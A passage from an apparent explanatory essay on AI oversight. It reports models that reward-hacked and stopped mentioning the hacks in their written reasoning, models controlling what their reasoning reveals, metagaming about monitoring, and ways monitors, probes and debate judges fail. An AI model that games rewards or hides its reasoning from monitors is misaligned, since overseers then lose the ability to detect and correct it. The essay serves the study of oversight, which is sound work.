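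Google later did it by accident. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61% over the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

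Together, these figures imply that silent hacking roughly quadrupled. If the model began with 1,000 hacks, about 112 were silent. A 26% increase would bring the total to 1,260, of which about 459 would be silent. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features that tend to accompany hacking, not to a count of hacks. Someone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen the problem shrink by more than half.

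Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

The affected run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. Even after the mistaken penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor reading its reasoning could have caught many of them. But ordinary training pressure was enough to make that reasoning less informative, with no sign that the model set out to deceive anyone.

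A model could also become good at controlling what it writes without any such accident. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet. Critics of the chain worry about this kind of uneven advantage. An overseer could score close to such a model on every published test and still lose much of the benefit of reading its reasoning.

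Some models also reason more about oversight itself. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for any reasoning about how somebody will score or monitor the model's behaviour, and found that it had increased in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Metagaming is harmless by itself, but a model has to think about monitoring to evade it. For now, a model's reasoning often shows when it is metagaming, but OpenAI warns that later training may remove that sign.

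### Losing access

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, examines how long developers can expect to keep these advantages. It draws on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concludes that oversight probably will get worse unless developers act to protect it.

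Written reasoning is the most informative source they found, but future models might do most of their reasoning in internal states that people can't read, which would remove that source. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will become standard. Models may also store memories in a form other than text, or keep learning after release. An overseer would then be watching a successor that no longer matched the model it had inspected and approved.

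Watching only what a model does provides a minimum level of oversight, and works where an action is obviously harmful. It would do little to expose a flawed safety argument. Taylor and colleagues also think that models' growing ability to recognise tests already threatens some audits.

A developer can also examine a model's internal states. The simplest tools are linear probes, small classifiers that look for a pattern in those states, such as one that tends to appear when the model lies. Companies have begun to use probes in some products. More advanced methods are still experimental, and Taylor and colleagues don't think they are mature enough to replace a model's written reasoning if developers lose access to it.

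Because developers control training, they can also train models to admit to misbehaviour. Many of the experts thought this could become central to oversight with enough work. The main doubt is whether a model that confesses in training will also confess in deployment, particularly if it has learned to tell the two apart.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the same work, says existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. It adds that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on. The forecasts also stop at the point where AI fully automates AI research, and much of a long chain would lie beyond that point.

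Access therefore helps against a better deceiver only under certain conditions. If the successor is good at writing misleading answers but still reasons openly, a much weaker overseer can catch it by reading its reasoning. If the successor is also better at hiding its reasoning, that method fails, and the overseer has to rely on internal states, which a model may find harder to disguise than words. Even that may not be enough. In Cooney and colleagues' study, the detectors that did not read the reasoning were unreliable on lies that came from training.

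### A fixed level of competence

In a forum comment, one researcher who works on debate suspects that a good monitor needs some baseline of ability, including the capacity to consider that what it has been told is false. Once a monitor reaches that baseline, the gap between it and the model it monitors may matter much less. When a weak model judged the debates, it often believed the dishonest debater despite clear evidence to the contrary, and prompts did little to make it consider that a debater might be lying. The problem mostly went away when a more capable model took over as judge.

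This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a more capable judge is both better in absolute terms and closer to the debaters. (The researcher had also done little or no retraining of the weak judge, which might have fixed the problem too.) A clearer test would vary the two models separately. Suppose that the threshold view puts the necessary level at 70, and the gap view says that an overseer can manage a successor up to 10 points ahead:

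| Overseer | Successor | Threshold view | Gap view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65 | Fails | Works |
| 60 | 90 | Fails | Fails |
| 75 | 80 | Works | Works |
| 75 | 110 | Works | Fails |

Only the first and last rows distinguish the two views. An experimenter could keep the same overseer and make the successor stronger, which should make no difference if only a threshold matters. Or the experimenter could improve both models by the same amount, which should make no difference if only the gap matters.

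Several experiments have kept the overseer fixed, with conflicting results. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students recovered less of the gap in chess, as expected on the gap view, but more on the language tests. Zhou and colleagues tested a judge on mathematics, and it missed far more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak model's, which counts against a fixed threshold. In *FormalJudge*, larger agents were also harder for ordinary judges to assess, but formal checks made even the smallest judge good enough.

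A formula can cover both views. Suppose that checking a successor of ability *S* requires an overseer of ability at least

*c* + *kS*,

where *c* and *k* depend on the kind of work and the method of oversight. If *k* is 0, the overseer needs a fixed level of competence. If *k* is 1, it has to improve point for point with its successor, as the gap view says. In between, the gap can safely grow. With *c* = 20 and *k* = 0.5, an overseer at 60 can check a successor at 80, and an overseer at 80 can check one at 120.

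In the numerical model by Engels and colleagues, *k* is the slope of the successor's line divided by the slope of the overseer's. *k* was close to 0 in Debate, where more capable debaters were no harder to judge. It was below 1 in Mafia and above 1 in Backdoor Code, where the overseer would have to improve faster than the models it checked. So how fast an overseer must improve relative to those models probably depends on the kind of oversight.

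### What a threshold would change

Premise 3 of the argument for the chain is that an overseer slightly weaker than its successor can check that successor well enough. On the threshold view, any overseer above a certain level can check any successor well enough. If so, the small-gap premise would be unnecessary, and an abrupt jump in the successor's abilities would do no harm.

The argument would depend more on the first AI in the chain being competent as well as trustworthy, and on every later overseer staying above the threshold. Later overseers might not stay above it, since new versions of a model sometimes get worse at particular things. The threshold also applies to particular abilities, such as suspecting a lie, so an overseer with uneven abilities could fail to qualify even if its successor had exactly the same strengths and weaknesses.

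Taken literally, the threshold view also makes the chain unnecessary, because a developer could keep using one trusted overseer to check every successor. Few people would trust a model from 2026 to check a superintelligence, so a more believable version is that *k* is small for some kinds of work, or that the threshold holds over a limited range of successors.

A fixed threshold is hardest to defend for deception. To catch a lie, the overseer has to suspect it and then work out which statement is false, and a better liar can make that harder. In the debates with the weak judge, clear evidence against the dishonest side was available, but the judge failed to use it. A stronger judge could use such evidence, but would help less if the successor had chosen what evidence the judge saw.

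The threshold view is most convincing where the overseer has evidence that the successor can't influence, such as a proof checker's verdict or a customer's true record. Greater skill at deception helps the successor little there, because the overseer doesn't have to rely on its claims. But where the successor supplies most of the evidence, as it would in a new field of research, the overseer probably needs to be more competent the better the successor is at deceiving.
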